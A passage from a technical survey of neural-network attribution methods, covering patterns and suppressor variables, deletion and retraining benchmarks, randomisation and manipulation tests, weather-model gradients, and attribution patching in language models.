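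In the two-input example, let v be the variance of d. The variance of z is 1, so C is

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 1 + v | v |
| **x₂** | v | v |

With weights of 1 and −1, the first row gives (1 + v) − v = 1 and the second gives v − v = 0. The variance of f is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0) however strong the noise is.

If the inputs are uncorrelated, a_i is w_i · Var(x_i) / Var(f), so the weight and the pattern always have the same sign. Haufe and colleagues note that real brain recordings rarely meet this condition.

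The formula was tested on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 recordings from 64 channels in a square grid. The signal reached the upper left and lower left of the grid, and a stronger distractor reached the upper left and upper right. The patterns correlated at 0.96 to 0.99 with the true map of the signal, compared with 0.44 for the weights of an ordinary logistic regression. Penalising large weights, a common way to get simpler maps, raised the weights' correlation to only 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty.

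They also examined a real recording from scalp electrodes, for which the true map is unknown. They extracted five brain rhythms and checked whether a single electrical source in the brain could have produced each map. The best-fitting source's map correlated at 0.96 to 0.98 with the patterns and at 0.27 to 0.56 with the weights, so the patterns are at least physically plausible.

A pattern doesn't show which inputs the model used, though. If we add a third input to the example, x₃ = z + e, where e is separate noise, the model x₁ − x₂ is still perfect and can give x₃ a weight of zero. But the pattern for x₃ is Cov(x₃, z) = 1, the same as for x₁. For a linear regression fitted by least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each input and the target, which we can calculate without training a model. In the simulations, this covariance recovered the signal as well as the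 patterns did.

This limits what the method can establish in more complex models. *Translating phenotypic prediction models from big to small anatomical MRI data* uses a convolutional network and calculates the covariance between each point of a brain scan and the final prediction. The resulting map linked worse cognitive scores to greater loss of grey matter, which is consistent with other research on ageing. However, the map would also highlight a region that the network did not use if that region varied with the prediction.

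### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) extended patterns to deep networks in *Learning how to explain neural networks*. They object that even for a linear model, guided backpropagation and LRP do not give the correct explanation, by which they mean one that recovers the signal. Their two methods estimate a pattern for every neuron from the training data. PatternNet then works back through the network using the patterns in place of the weights, while PatternAttribution uses each weight multiplied by its pattern, w_i a_i.

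In a linear model, PatternAttribution is a version of input times gradient with a different reference point. The part of the input that carries the signal is a · f(x), which is (1, 0) at the input (3, 2). The remainder, (2, 2), is the estimated noise, and it serves as the reference. The scores are

(3 − 2) · 1 = 1 and (2 − 2) · (−1) = 0.

The attributions add up to f(3, 2) − f(2, 2) = 1, so they are complete. x₂ contributed −2 relative to (0, 0), because it cancelled the noise in x₁, but it contributed nothing relative to (2, 2), which has the same noise and no signal.

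| Score at (3, 2) | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Input times gradient | 3 | −2 |
| PatternNet | 1 | 0 |
| PatternAttribution | 1 | 0 |

PatternAttribution also avoids one weakness of plain patterns by giving a score of zero to any input with a weight of zero. But in a linear model its scores are w_i a_i f(x), so the maps for different predictions differ only in scale and cannot show what was unusual about a particular patient or picture.

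### Which methods give a suppressor a score of zero

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores for a slightly more general case. Both inputs contain normally distributed noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c, and only x₁ contains the target. The best classifier is linear, and its weights satisfy

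w₂ = −w₁ · c · s₁/s₂.

It therefore uses x₂ whenever c is not zero. The table lists what happens to the score of x₂ in that case.

| Score for the suppressor | Methods |
|---|---|
| Generally not zero | Gradient, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP, counterfactual explanations, partial dependence plots, permutation importance, pixel flipping |
| Zero | Activation patterns, PatternNet, PatternAttribution, M-plots, FIRM, Shapley values based on explained variance |

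M-plots show the model's average output among examples with a given value of one input, and FIRM measures how much that average varies. The Shapley values in the last row divide the variance that the full model explains among the inputs. Training a separate model for each subset of inputs gives a different result.

Input times gradient is not on their list, but the usual version of SHAP gives x₂ a score of w₂x₂ here, which is the same thing. Integrated gradients with a zero reference does too. (The paper prints a formula with squared inputs, which cannot be right for a model whose gradient is constant.)

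All the methods that return zero use the correlations in the training data. A variation on the first example shows why they need more than the model and the input. Let x₁ = d and x₂ = d − z. The best model is still x₁ − x₂ = z, but now x₁ is the suppressor. At d = 3 and z = 1, the input is (3, 2) and the output is 1, as before. A method that uses only the model and the input must therefore return the same scores in both examples, so it cannot identify the suppressor in both.

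One version of SHAP takes the correlations into account but still gives x₂ a nonzero score, which then also depends on the value of x₁.

Many studies check whether an explanation is faithful by pixel flipping, which means removing inputs and measuring how much worse the predictions become. Here, removing the suppressor x₂ raises the mean squared error by w₁²c²s₁², so a method would score better on this check for highlighting x₂.

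### Benchmarks with suppressors built in

In their 2021 benchmark, Wilming and colleagues used 8-by-8-pixel pictures with a signal and a distractor in the same corners as in Haufe and colleagues' simulations. They created 100 datasets of 1,000 pictures at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. At the highest strength, the classifiers were almost perfect. They treated the pixels containing the signal as the correct answer for attribution and counted any score for another pixel as an error.

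One measure is the probability that a pixel with signal outranks a pixel without it, so chance level is 0.5. At the highest signal strength, activation patterns, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to 1. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, and SHAP and LRP fell in between. The other measure, precision among the highest-scoring pixels, gave a similar ranking of the methods.

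For explanations of single images, PatternNet and PatternAttribution did best, followed by the gradient and then LRP. On a linear model, LRP-z ranks the pixels exactly as input times gradient does, so multiplying by the input seems to have made the results worse by this standard, probably because the pixels contained far more noise than signal. Even at its strongest, the signal had a weight of 8% in the mixture, while the distractor and the other noise had 46% each. Multiplying the gradient by these pixel values raises the scores wherever the distractor is strong.

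PatternNet and PatternAttribution produced nearly the same map for a single picture as for the whole dataset, and the map barely resembled the picture. The formula for linear models predicts this. The weak dependence on the individual picture was no disadvantage here, because the signal was always in the same place.

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark and colleagues moved on to nonlinear tasks. Their pictures, 64 by 64 pixels in size, contain T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. There are four tasks:

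- **Linear.** A T in one corner or an L in the opposite corner determines the class.
- **Multiplicative.** The shapes are in the same places but change the background by multiplication.
- **Moving.** The T or L can appear anywhere, in any of four rotations.
- **Both shapes.** Each picture has a T and an L, either of which can be brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the two match.

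The background consists of independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes the pixels around a shape resemble the noise underneath it, so those pixels can act as suppressors. Clark and colleagues applied 16 methods to linear classifiers, fully connected networks and convolutional networks. They measured the share of the total score that fell on the shapes, how far the scores would have to be moved to match the shapes, and the precision among the top-ranked pixels.

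In most cases, the explanations were worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise, especially for moving shapes. On two tasks with smoothed noise, a simple edge filter that does not use the model outperformed nearly all of the attribution methods. The study tested the gradient but not input times gradient. The closest substitute is integrated gradients with a zero reference, which gives the same pixel ranking as input times gradient on the linear classifier. Most methods performed about equally well within each combination of task and model, so the results give little reason to prefer either the gradient or input times gradient.

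Clark and colleagues attribute the drop to suppressors. The linear classifier does seem to have used them, because its accuracy rose from 89.7% to 100% with smoothed noise even though the shapes were fainter. But the fainter shapes could by themselves have made the explanations worse. For moving shapes, the signal's weight fell from 0.575 to 0.375. Only the task with both shapes used the same signal strength for both kinds of noise.

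PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task and on the task with both shapes, but less well in most other nonlinear settings, particularly with moving shapes. A pattern is an average over the training data, and when a shape can appear anywhere, the average has no clear location.

### Is the score an error?

Wilming and colleagues propose a minimum requirement that an input should count as important only if it is statistically related to the target. They believe people already assume such a relationship when told that an input is important. The requirement makes sense for someone looking for biomarkers. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that a counterfactual explanation, which suggests how to change the inputs to get a different prediction, may involve changing a suppressor that has no effect on the target in the real world. In the example, lowering x₂ from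 2 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 3, while z remains 1.

That same change is the best argument for giving x₂ a score. If x₂ comes from a sensor that fails and reads 0, the prediction will be 3, so an engineer needs to know that the model depends on x₂. In the medical example, an auditor who asks whether the model uses the patient's sex should learn that it does. Haufe and colleagues do not consider such weights a flaw, since the model needs them to remove noise. But *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that a model may use an attribute only to remove its influence from other inputs, so the auditor should interpret the score with care.

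If an attribution method should describe the model, 3 and −2 are correct contributions relative to zero. A benchmark that expects zero for x₂ tests for "true drivers" in the other sense, inputs that carry information about the target. Using the scores to find biomarkers would still be a mistake, even with a more accurate attribution method. Patterns would remove the suppressors, but they do not identify causes either. A symptom would get a high pattern value because it is related to the disease, but treating the symptom may not cure the disease.

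The requirement also excludes too much when inputs interact. In the *XAI-TRIS* task with both shapes, a pixel in the T is equally likely to be brighter or darker in either class. Like a suppressor, it is independent of the class on its own, and it is informative only in combination with the L. The requirement would therefore rule out every pixel in the picture if it were applied to single pixels. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting pixels that determine the class by construction, but someone with real data has no list of such pixels. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that nonlinear problems need a clearer definition of importance.

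### Correlated inputs and retraining

Correlated inputs cause a second problem, because the model's own division of work between them can change from one training run to the next, as Krell and colleagues found. Take again the two inputs from the discussion of the sea-temperature benchmark, with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.995, where the target is x₁. These three models all predict well:

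| Weights | Mean squared error | Products at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.01 | 0 and 1 |
| 1.5 and −0.5 | 0.0025 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

The products correctly describe each model and always add up to 1, but the split differs between models. In the third model, x₂ appears to lower the output.

To see why training leaves this open, let p be the error in the sum of the two weights and q the error in their difference. For a correlation of ρ, the mean squared error is

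½(1 + ρ)p² + ½(1 − ρ)q².

At ρ = 0.995, the coefficients are 0.9975 and 0.0025, so an error in the difference between the weights adds about 1/400 as much to the loss as an equal error in their sum. Gradient descent also corrects it about 400 times more slowly. If training stops before the error is corrected, the difference still depends on the random starting weights. If the two inputs are identical, gradient descent never changes the difference. The difference also depends on the training data. In a least-squares regression, the variance across samples is about 400 times as large for the difference between the estimated weights as for their sum.

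Larger networks have many more ways to divide the work. In *XAI-TRIS*, different architectures with similar accuracy could produce very different explanations.

Haufe and colleagues report that recordings from the same person in the same session often led to considerably different weights, while the patterns remained fairly stable. The recordings also contained different noise, so retraining was not the only cause of the different weights. The formula explains why the patterns were stable, since changing the weights from (1, 0) to (1.5, −0.5) changes the covariances between the inputs and the output by only 0.0025. But the patterns are stable partly because they do not distinguish between the two inputs, which both have patterns close to 1 whichever one the model relies on.

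Retraining will not reveal a suppressor, although it can reveal an arbitrary division between similar inputs. In the example with z and d, every model that predicts perfectly from x₁ and x₂ must subtract x₂. In the simulations of Haufe and colleagues, the weights in the upper right of the grid, where there was no signal, were highly stable across datasets, and a significance test would have confirmed that they were not zero.

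## Tests on ordinary trained networks, where the true contributions are unknown

Most networks that people want to explain are trained on real photographs, text or measurements, so there are no known correct contributions to compare with the scores. Researchers instead test for properties that good scores should have. Deleting the highest-scored inputs should change the output a lot, and replacing the trained weights with random ones should change the scores. In weather forecasting, researchers can also compare a network's gradients with those of conventional forecast models.

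### Deleting the highest-scored inputs

A deletion test ranks the inputs by score, replaces them with a neutral value, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the output after each step. The faster the output falls, the better the ranking. Researchers usually summarise the result by the area under the curve of output against the number of inputs replaced. For images, this test is the *pixel flipping* mentioned earlier.

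In the river forecast, f = 3a + 0.5b at a = 0.1 and b = 4, input times gradient ranks b first, and setting b to zero lowers the forecast from 2.3 to 0.3. The gradient alone ranks a first, and setting a to zero lowers the forecast only to 2.0. In any linear model, deleting inputs in descending order of input times gradient lowers the output as fast as possible, provided the replacement value is zero. If each input is replaced by its average instead, the best order comes from multiplying the gradient by the input's difference from its average. The test therefore favours methods whose reference point matches the replacement value. It also checks only the order of the scores, not their size.

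*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports results for ViT-B/16, an image transformer, on 565 photographs. The paper describes attribution as a game in which two players choose paths from the output back to the inputs, and derives a new rule, the routing game, from this description. The table shows the share of the score that fell on the object and the area under the output curve for the first 20% of flips (lower is better). LRP-γ and AttnLRP are variants of layer-wise relevance propagation.

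| Method | Share on the object | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 7.50 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| Routing game, tuned for location | 0.711 | 7.48 |

The main comparison includes the plain gradient, which came last on both measures, but omits input times gradient, so it can't show whether multiplying by the input helps. The closest substitute is a result for VGG-16, a ReLU network, on which LRP-ε did best at pixel flipping. In ReLU networks, LRP-ε equals input times gradient when ε is negligible. But each method's settings were tuned, and a large ε changes the scores by suppressing units with small totals, so the version of LRP-ε tested may have differed from input times gradient.

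SmoothGrad averages gradients, so it still measures sensitivity, yet it closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the plain gradient and the best method. Much of the plain gradient's poor result is therefore probably due to noise, and less of it to the difference between sensitivity and contribution. The routing game put the most score on the object but did clearly worse than LRP at pixel flipping, which is another reason not to treat agreement with a mask as proof that an explanation is correct.

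### Inputs unlike the training data

A photograph with thousands of blanked-out pixels is unlike the images the network was trained on. The output may fall because the deleted pixels held the evidence, or because the blanks themselves disrupt the network. Scattered blanks also create more edges than a single patch of the same area, so a noisy attribution map could score well because of this disruption, even if it locates the evidence poorly.

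Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, cite a further objection by Wang and Wang. One can search directly for the deletion order that changes the prediction most, but that order does not necessarily describe how the network processes the intact image.

The problem is worse for physical data. Higgs and colleagues point out that atmospheric variables balance one another, so changing one alone usually produces a state that cannot occur. They suggest changing physically coherent groups of variables together.

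Hooker and colleagues responded in 2019 with *remove and retrain*, or ROAR:

1. Compute a map for every picture in the dataset, including the training pictures.
2. Delete the same share of top-scoring pixels from each picture.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on altered test pictures.

The new network was trained on images with holes, so the holes are no longer unusual. If it is still inaccurate, the deleted pixels must have held information about the class. By this standard, many popular attribution methods were no better than random selection at identifying informative pixels.

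### Why retraining gave such poor results

Cai and colleagues repeated ROAR on three small image datasets, deleting 90% of the pixels. The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random deletion. Their ranking changed between datasets, with integrated gradients first on one and last on another.

They think the test is mainly at fault. ROAR rewards a method for finding everything in a picture that could reveal the class, but an attribution method is supposed to find what a particular network used. Suppose two inputs carry the same information and the network uses only the first. A correct method gives the second a score of zero. ROAR then deletes the first input, and the new network learns to use the second, so its accuracy doesn't fall.

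Negative scores cause another leak, which Cai and colleagues call the *sign issue*. In an invented dataset with ten classes of 100 pictures each, grass appears in 60 pictures of cows, 20 pictures of dogs and no others. A picture with grass is a cow 75% of the time, so grass gets a high positive score in the cow pictures and a negative score in the dog pictures. Deleting the highest-scoring inputs removes the grass from the cow pictures but leaves it in the dog pictures. Grass was only weak evidence for a dog in the original data, but it now appears only in dog pictures, so the new network can use it to recognise 20 of them with certainty.

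Even part of the right object can have a negative score. If an ear raises the raw score for "dog" by 1 and the raw score for "wolf" by 3, it can lower the probability of "dog". A negative score for the ear is then correct for that probability, but ROAR leaves the ear in the picture.

One remedy is to delete pixels by the absolute size of their scores. In an example with integrated gradients, deleting 90% of the pixels this way lowered accuracy to 6% below that of random deletion. The other is to keep the highest-scored pixels and delete the rest. Keeping the top tenth gave an accuracy more than 20% higher than keeping the tenth that ROAR leaves, although the altered pictures looked similar.

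Retraining also takes a lot of computation, so Cai and colleagues adjust only the final classification layer of the network they want to explain, using 10% of the training data and 10% of the usual number of passes through it. This is about 100 times as fast as full retraining, and it keeps the test closer to the original network because the earlier layers don't change. The final measure is the difference in accuracy between keeping the highest-scored pixels and deleting the pixels with the largest absolute scores, accumulated over deletion rates from 10% to 90%.

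By this measure, integrated gradients came first on all three small datasets. On ResNet50, a convolutional network for photographs, input times gradient beat the plain gradient, and methods with a reference point generally beat those without one.

This result calls for caution because the deleted pixels were set to the same value that integrated gradients used as its reference, which favors methods that use that reference. Cai and colleagues also justify their test partly by the fact that it ranks integrated gradients first, as theory predicts, so the test can't count as independent support for that theory.

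Keeping pixels can also leak information, because the choice of pixels depends on the class that the map explains. A useless method that kept the left half of every cat picture and the right half of every dog picture might score very well, since the adjusted layer could learn to tell the classes apart by which half is blank.

### The failure on a transformer

On SwinT, a transformer for images, integrated gradients did almost exactly as well as random scores, and input times gradient performed similarly. Cai and colleagues suggest two causes. One is a long flat stretch between the reference and the picture, along which extra gradient samples add nothing. The other is cancellation, for which they give the example

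f = (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1).

With a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns zero to both inputs at (1, 1), although changing either one alone would change the output. The paper that gives this example argues that adding noise to the points on the path solves the problem, and a noisy version of integrated gradients did better on SwinT. But noise cannot help in this example, because the gradient is 2(x₁ − x₂) for the first input and the negative of that for the second, so zero-mean noise averages out and both scores stay at zero. Shapley values are also zero, because the output is the same at (1, 1) as at the reference.

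Layer normalisation may explain the flat stretch, as it may have with BERT. A Swin transformer cuts the picture into small patches, turns each patch into a vector with a linear step, and immediately normalises that vector. Most of the path from a zero reference would then be flat, apart from the effect of the linear step's biases. If this is right, a different reference might help more than a different way of averaging.

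### Replacing the weights with random ones

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simpler check in 2018. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. A map that hardly changes cannot reveal much about what the network learned.

Some methods fail the test. *Playing the Network Backward* repeated it and found that on VGG-16, LRP-ε maps still had a rank correlation of 0.341 with the originals after every layer had random weights. A measure that compares edge directions gave 0.457. On ViT-B/16, the untuned version of the routing game, which is equivalent to an LRP rule, kept the most structure, with a rank correlation of 0.454.

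Multiplying by the input is enough to produce a resemblance of this size. Let x be a pixel value, and let g and g′ be its gradients in the trained and the random network. Suppose all three are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Most maps display the absolute values |xg| and |xg′|. With q = 2/π, as in the calculation for the sea-temperature benchmark,

Cov(|xg|, |xg′|) = E[x²]·E|g|·E|g′| − (E|x|)²·E|g|·E|g′| = q − q²,

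and each absolute value has a variance of 1 − q². The correlation is therefore

(q − q²) / (1 − q²) = q / (1 + q) ≈ 0.39.

Two unrelated gradients thus produce maps with a correlation of 0.39, because both are multiplied by the same image. Real pixels aren't normally distributed and the published figures are rank correlations, so it may be a coincidence that 0.39 is close to 0.341.

By the same reasoning, a product map can show the photograph clearly even when the gradient is noise. If g is standard normal noise, |xg| is on average 0.8 times |x|. A single pixel can be far from this average, but the mean over an 8 by 8 block of pixels with similar values is typically within about 9% of it. A sharp product map is therefore not evidence that the network used the object it shows.

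The randomisation test can show that the maps from a trained and a randomised network resemble each other because of the picture, but this resemblance isn't evidence that multiplying inputs by gradients gives wrong scores. Relative to a black picture, a black pixel contributes nothing in any network, trained or random. In a linear model, the products w_i x_i are exactly right before and after the weights change, and the two maps will still resemble each other.

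Passing the test also proves little. The plain gradient can pass easily because noisy gradients from two unrelated sets of weights look different. A pattern of random dots generated from the weights would pass too.

*Playing the Network Backward* adds a measure that compares the paths from output to input instead of the finished maps. Each method spreads its weight over many such paths, and the paper calculates the distance between the distributions before and after weights are randomized. As soon as the first layer had random weights, this distance rose close to its level for fully random networks. The backward calculation had therefore changed, even though some maps still looked alike.

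### Changing the map while the output stays the same

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, left the network alone and altered the picture. They chose a target map, for instance the map for a photograph of a cat, and looked for a tiny change to a photograph of a dog that would produce it. The method is gradient descent on

‖h(x′) − h_target‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

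where x is the original photograph, x′ the altered one, h the map and g the network's output. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output where it was. A ReLU network has no useful second derivatives, so they used softplus units during the search and then tested the result on the original ReLU network.

"Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame" reports tests in which photographs were altered to make VGG-16's attribution maps match chosen targets. The tests covered six methods, including the gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients and a version of LRP, with 100 randomly chosen photographs for each. The altered maps closely resembled their targets, and multiplying by the input did not prevent this. The photographs looked almost unchanged, the predicted class stayed the same every time, and the output typically moved by about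 0.001. One map displayed a sentence stating that the explanation was manipulated.

Their explanation is curvature. The gradient at a point is perpendicular to the surface on which the output is constant. If that surface is strongly curved, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way while the output stays put. A function with a tiny ripple shows the effect:

f = a + b + 0.002 · sin(1000(a − b)).

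At (1, 1) the output is 2. Raising a by 0.00157 and lowering b by the same amount leaves it at 2.

| Scores for a and b | At (1, 1) | After the small change |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3, −1 | −1, 3 |
| Input times gradient | 3, −1 | −1, 3 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 3, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Occlusion | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The figures are rounded. The gradient correctly measures sensitivity at both points. But 3 and −1 make little sense as contributions, since removing either input lowers the output by about 1. The integrated gradients attributions add up to 2 at both points, but the split between the inputs still changes.

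Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, in a network with softplus units, the curvature limits how much the gradient's direction can change, and that this curvature depends on how sharply the units bend. They recommend computing the explanation on a smoothed copy of the network, with gently bending softplus units in place of the ReLUs. This largely restored the original maps and made new attacks harder. It takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad has a similar effect but takes 10 to 50 of each. The smoothed copy is a different function, though, so its gradient is not exactly the sensitivity of the network that made the prediction.

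Someone who controls the model has even more freedom. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) starts from the fact that real data fill only a thin sheet in the space of possible inputs. The outputs on the sheet determine the slopes along it but not the slopes at right angles to it. That person can therefore train the model to keep its predictions on real data and choose the other slopes almost at will. The arbitrary number k in the DNA example was a simple case of this.

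### Weather models and their adjoints

Meteorologists often want the sensitivity itself. They use it to find which small errors in today's measurements would most affect the forecast of tomorrow's storm, so they can send an aircraft to take extra readings there. They also use sensitivities in *data assimilation*, which adjusts a model's starting state until its forecast fits the observations. Conventional models calculate these derivatives with an *adjoint*, a program that works backwards from one forecast quantity to all the starting values. Neural networks calculate them with backpropagation.

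Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, compared the two for Xynthia, a storm that hit Europe in 2010. Their network, SFNO, forecasts six hours at a time, so they ran it six times in a row, then backpropagated from the average kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay to the state of the atmosphere 36 hours earlier. For comparison, they used published adjoint results from COAMPS, a physics-based model.

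Both sets of gradients showed a narrow filament of moist air west of Portugal, and their patterns for temperature and wind were also very similar. The network's maps were coarser, despite its finer grid. The network relied heavily on geopotential, a measure of the height of pressure surfaces. It was also sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere, and the researchers knew no physical reason for this. They describe the comparison as purely qualitative because the models differ in their starting data, variables and resolution.

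They also tested the gradients by changing the starting state and running the network again. They multiplied each gradient by the square of the change the network forecast for that variable and scaled the result to the size of typical measurement errors, at most about 1 metre per second for wind and 1 degree for temperature. Adding this disturbance to the starting state strengthened the storm, and subtracting it weakened the storm by a similar amount. Moving the disturbance 20 degrees west had almost no effect. The gradient therefore predicted the network's response to changes of a realistic size, whether or not that response was physically correct.

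This procedure scales each sensitivity by a plausible measurement error rather than by the input's own value, as with the rain gauge and the clock in the river example.

Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, found further faults when they compared GraphCast, a graph neural network, and NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with neural networks, with the physics-based model MPAS-A. GraphCast's derivatives matched a numerical check to 15 digits, so any strange result had to come from the model, not the calculation.

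They disturbed the wind at a single point in the jet stream and followed the effect for six hours. In MPAS-A, the disturbance moved downstream. In GraphCast, part of it did too, but a strong response also stayed at the original point. They then worked backwards from the temperature at that point, which was sensitive to temperatures upstream in MPAS-A but only to the temperature at the point itself in GraphCast. NeuralGCM had more plausible patterns upstream but was noisy at several heights, probably because of its neural components. According to Higgs and colleagues, the 2026 journal version of the study reports the same faults.

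GraphCast's design may explain the response that stays in place. The network predicts how the atmosphere will change and adds that change to the current state, so a disturbance remains where it was unless the predicted change cancels it. In real weather, neighbouring points vary together, so a network can forecast well without learning how to handle a disturbance at a single point.

GraphCast's sensitivities to humidity were also about ten times as strong as MPAS-A's. Part of the difference may come from the benchmark, because MPAS-A's adjoint leaves out processes such as convection that depend heavily on moisture. The strongest sensitivities were mostly above the jet stream, where the air is extremely dry. The sensitivity per unit of humidity can be huge there even if no realistic change in humidity would affect the forecast much.

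The two studies are compatible. Baño-Medina and colleagues explained an average over a whole region, which smooths out noise, while Tian and colleagues looked at single points and used other networks. Neither group compared the gradient with input times gradient, because both wanted sensitivities.

Higgs and colleagues also describe a practical use of such gradients by Vonich and Hakim, who backpropagated through GraphCast to find corrections to its starting state. The corrections reduced the errors of ten-day forecasts by 86%. Part of that gain could come from offsetting GraphCast's own errors rather than fixing errors in the starting state. Running the corrected state through a physics-based model would help to separate the two effects.

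## Checks against direct interventions inside language models

Researchers can also apply the product to a model's internal activations. They multiply the change in an activation by its gradient to predict how replacing that activation would change the output. They can then replace it, run the rest of the model, and compare the result with the prediction. This check requires no artificial data or assumptions about what the model learned.

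### Swapping an activation

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token of the prompt, the *residual stream*, and every layer adds to it. *Attention heads* add information from other tokens, and small feedforward networks, or *MLPs*, process each token separately. To find out which of these components produce a behaviour, researchers use *activation patching*. It needs two prompts, such as the pair in Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, where one names Barcelona and asks for the country, and the other names Beijing:

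1. Run the model on the Barcelona prompt and record a metric, such as the log probability of "Spain".
2. Run it on the Beijing prompt and store the activations.
3. Run it on the Barcelona prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the stored value.
4. Record how much the metric changes.

Steps 3 and 4 require a separate run for each activation. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations. Neel Nanda therefore proposed *attribution patching*, which estimates the change as

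(a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a,

where a is the activation on the Barcelona prompt, a′ is its value on the Beijing prompt, L is the metric, and the gradient is taken at a. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every activation in the model.

Apart from the sign, this estimate is input times gradient with an explicit reference. The model really produces the reference value, so it is a possible value for that activation. The real swap is a form of occlusion that replaces the activation with a′ instead of zero. The effects of single swaps therefore need not add up to the effect of swapping everything, and a correct estimate of one swap isn't necessarily a fair share of the output.

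In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the estimate to the connections between components. They removed the connections with the smallest scores to find a *circuit*, a part of the network that produces the behaviour. On average across their tasks, this method recovered known circuits better than earlier automated methods that performed the swaps instead of estimating their effects.

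### How closely the estimates match the swaps

Kramár and colleagues use the estimates as a filter, ranking all the components and then actually swapping the highest-ranked ones. Underestimating a component is worse than overestimating it, because an underestimated component may never be checked, while an overestimated one wastes only one run. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, this procedure found the most influential components in fewer runs than the alternatives, such as swapping random groups. It did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated.

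Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared estimated and measured effects on *indirect object identification*, a task in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" and should continue with "Jessica". They tested eight models on 100 pairs of prompts with the names exchanged. For the outputs of attention layers, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was at least 0.93 in five models, but only 0.46 in GPT-2 Large and 0.40 in Qwen2-7B. For the outputs of MLPs, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.91.

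Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest measured effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of measured effects. Estimates with such errors can still rank components usefully. In GPT-2, they recovered 95% of the 20 most important attention heads for identifying indirect objects. But one head that detects repeated words ranked seventh by measured effect and only 27th by estimate, because its effect was underestimated by a factor of 4.4.

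The gradient may not be the only cause of the largest of these errors. When Zhang and Wang averaged the gradient over ten steps between a and a′ on a factual task with Pythia-410M, the error fell only from 69% to 64%. For a single component, the full integral along that path equals the effect of the swap exactly, so ten steps should remove most of the error unless the output is very irregular along the path. Alternatively, the measured and estimated swaps may have differed in some detail.

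### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

An attention head scores each available token by taking the dot product of the current token's *query* vector and that token's *key* vector. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head uses these weights to average the tokens' *value* vectors. If one key changes, its token's weight follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends.

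The attention weight follows the same curve as the two-class probability discussed earlier, with a slope of only about 0.0009 at a score of 7. If a swap lowers the score from 7 to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, but the estimated change is −9 × 0.0009, or about −0.008. Kramár and colleagues found that many of the important components that attribution patching missed were queries and keys of this kind. Their fix recomputes the softmax exactly with the swapped query or key, then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to the weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

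Small errors also matter when a component has opposing effects. If a head raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, its total effect is 0.10. A 10% error in the indirect effect can change −0.90 to −0.99, which reduces the estimated total to 0.01, one tenth of the correct value.

Kramár and colleagues disrupt such cancellations with a method called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Among the most badly underestimated neurons that GradDrop recovered, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with direct and indirect effects cancelling. A third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. Averaging absolute values discards the sign, so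 the result is no longer a contribution. GradDrop helps less when the estimates cover many prompts, because a cancellation on one prompt often doesn't occur on another.

### Correcting for curvature

The general error of attribution patching comes from the curvature that a single gradient ignores. With δ = a′ − a, its leading term is

½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. A natural shortcut is to use only the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that this was almost unrelated to the curvature of the whole network (a correlation of 0.04), and correcting with it produced errors above 750%. The relevant curvature arises mostly in the layers that follow the component.

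One can calculate δᵀHδ without building the matrix H by differentiating the product of the gradient and δ a second time. This correction lowered the error by 4% to 92% in 13 of the 14 combinations. In the other, Pythia-410M on indirect objects, it raised the error from 22% to 47% because the swap was too large for a single correction. Splitting the swap into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%.

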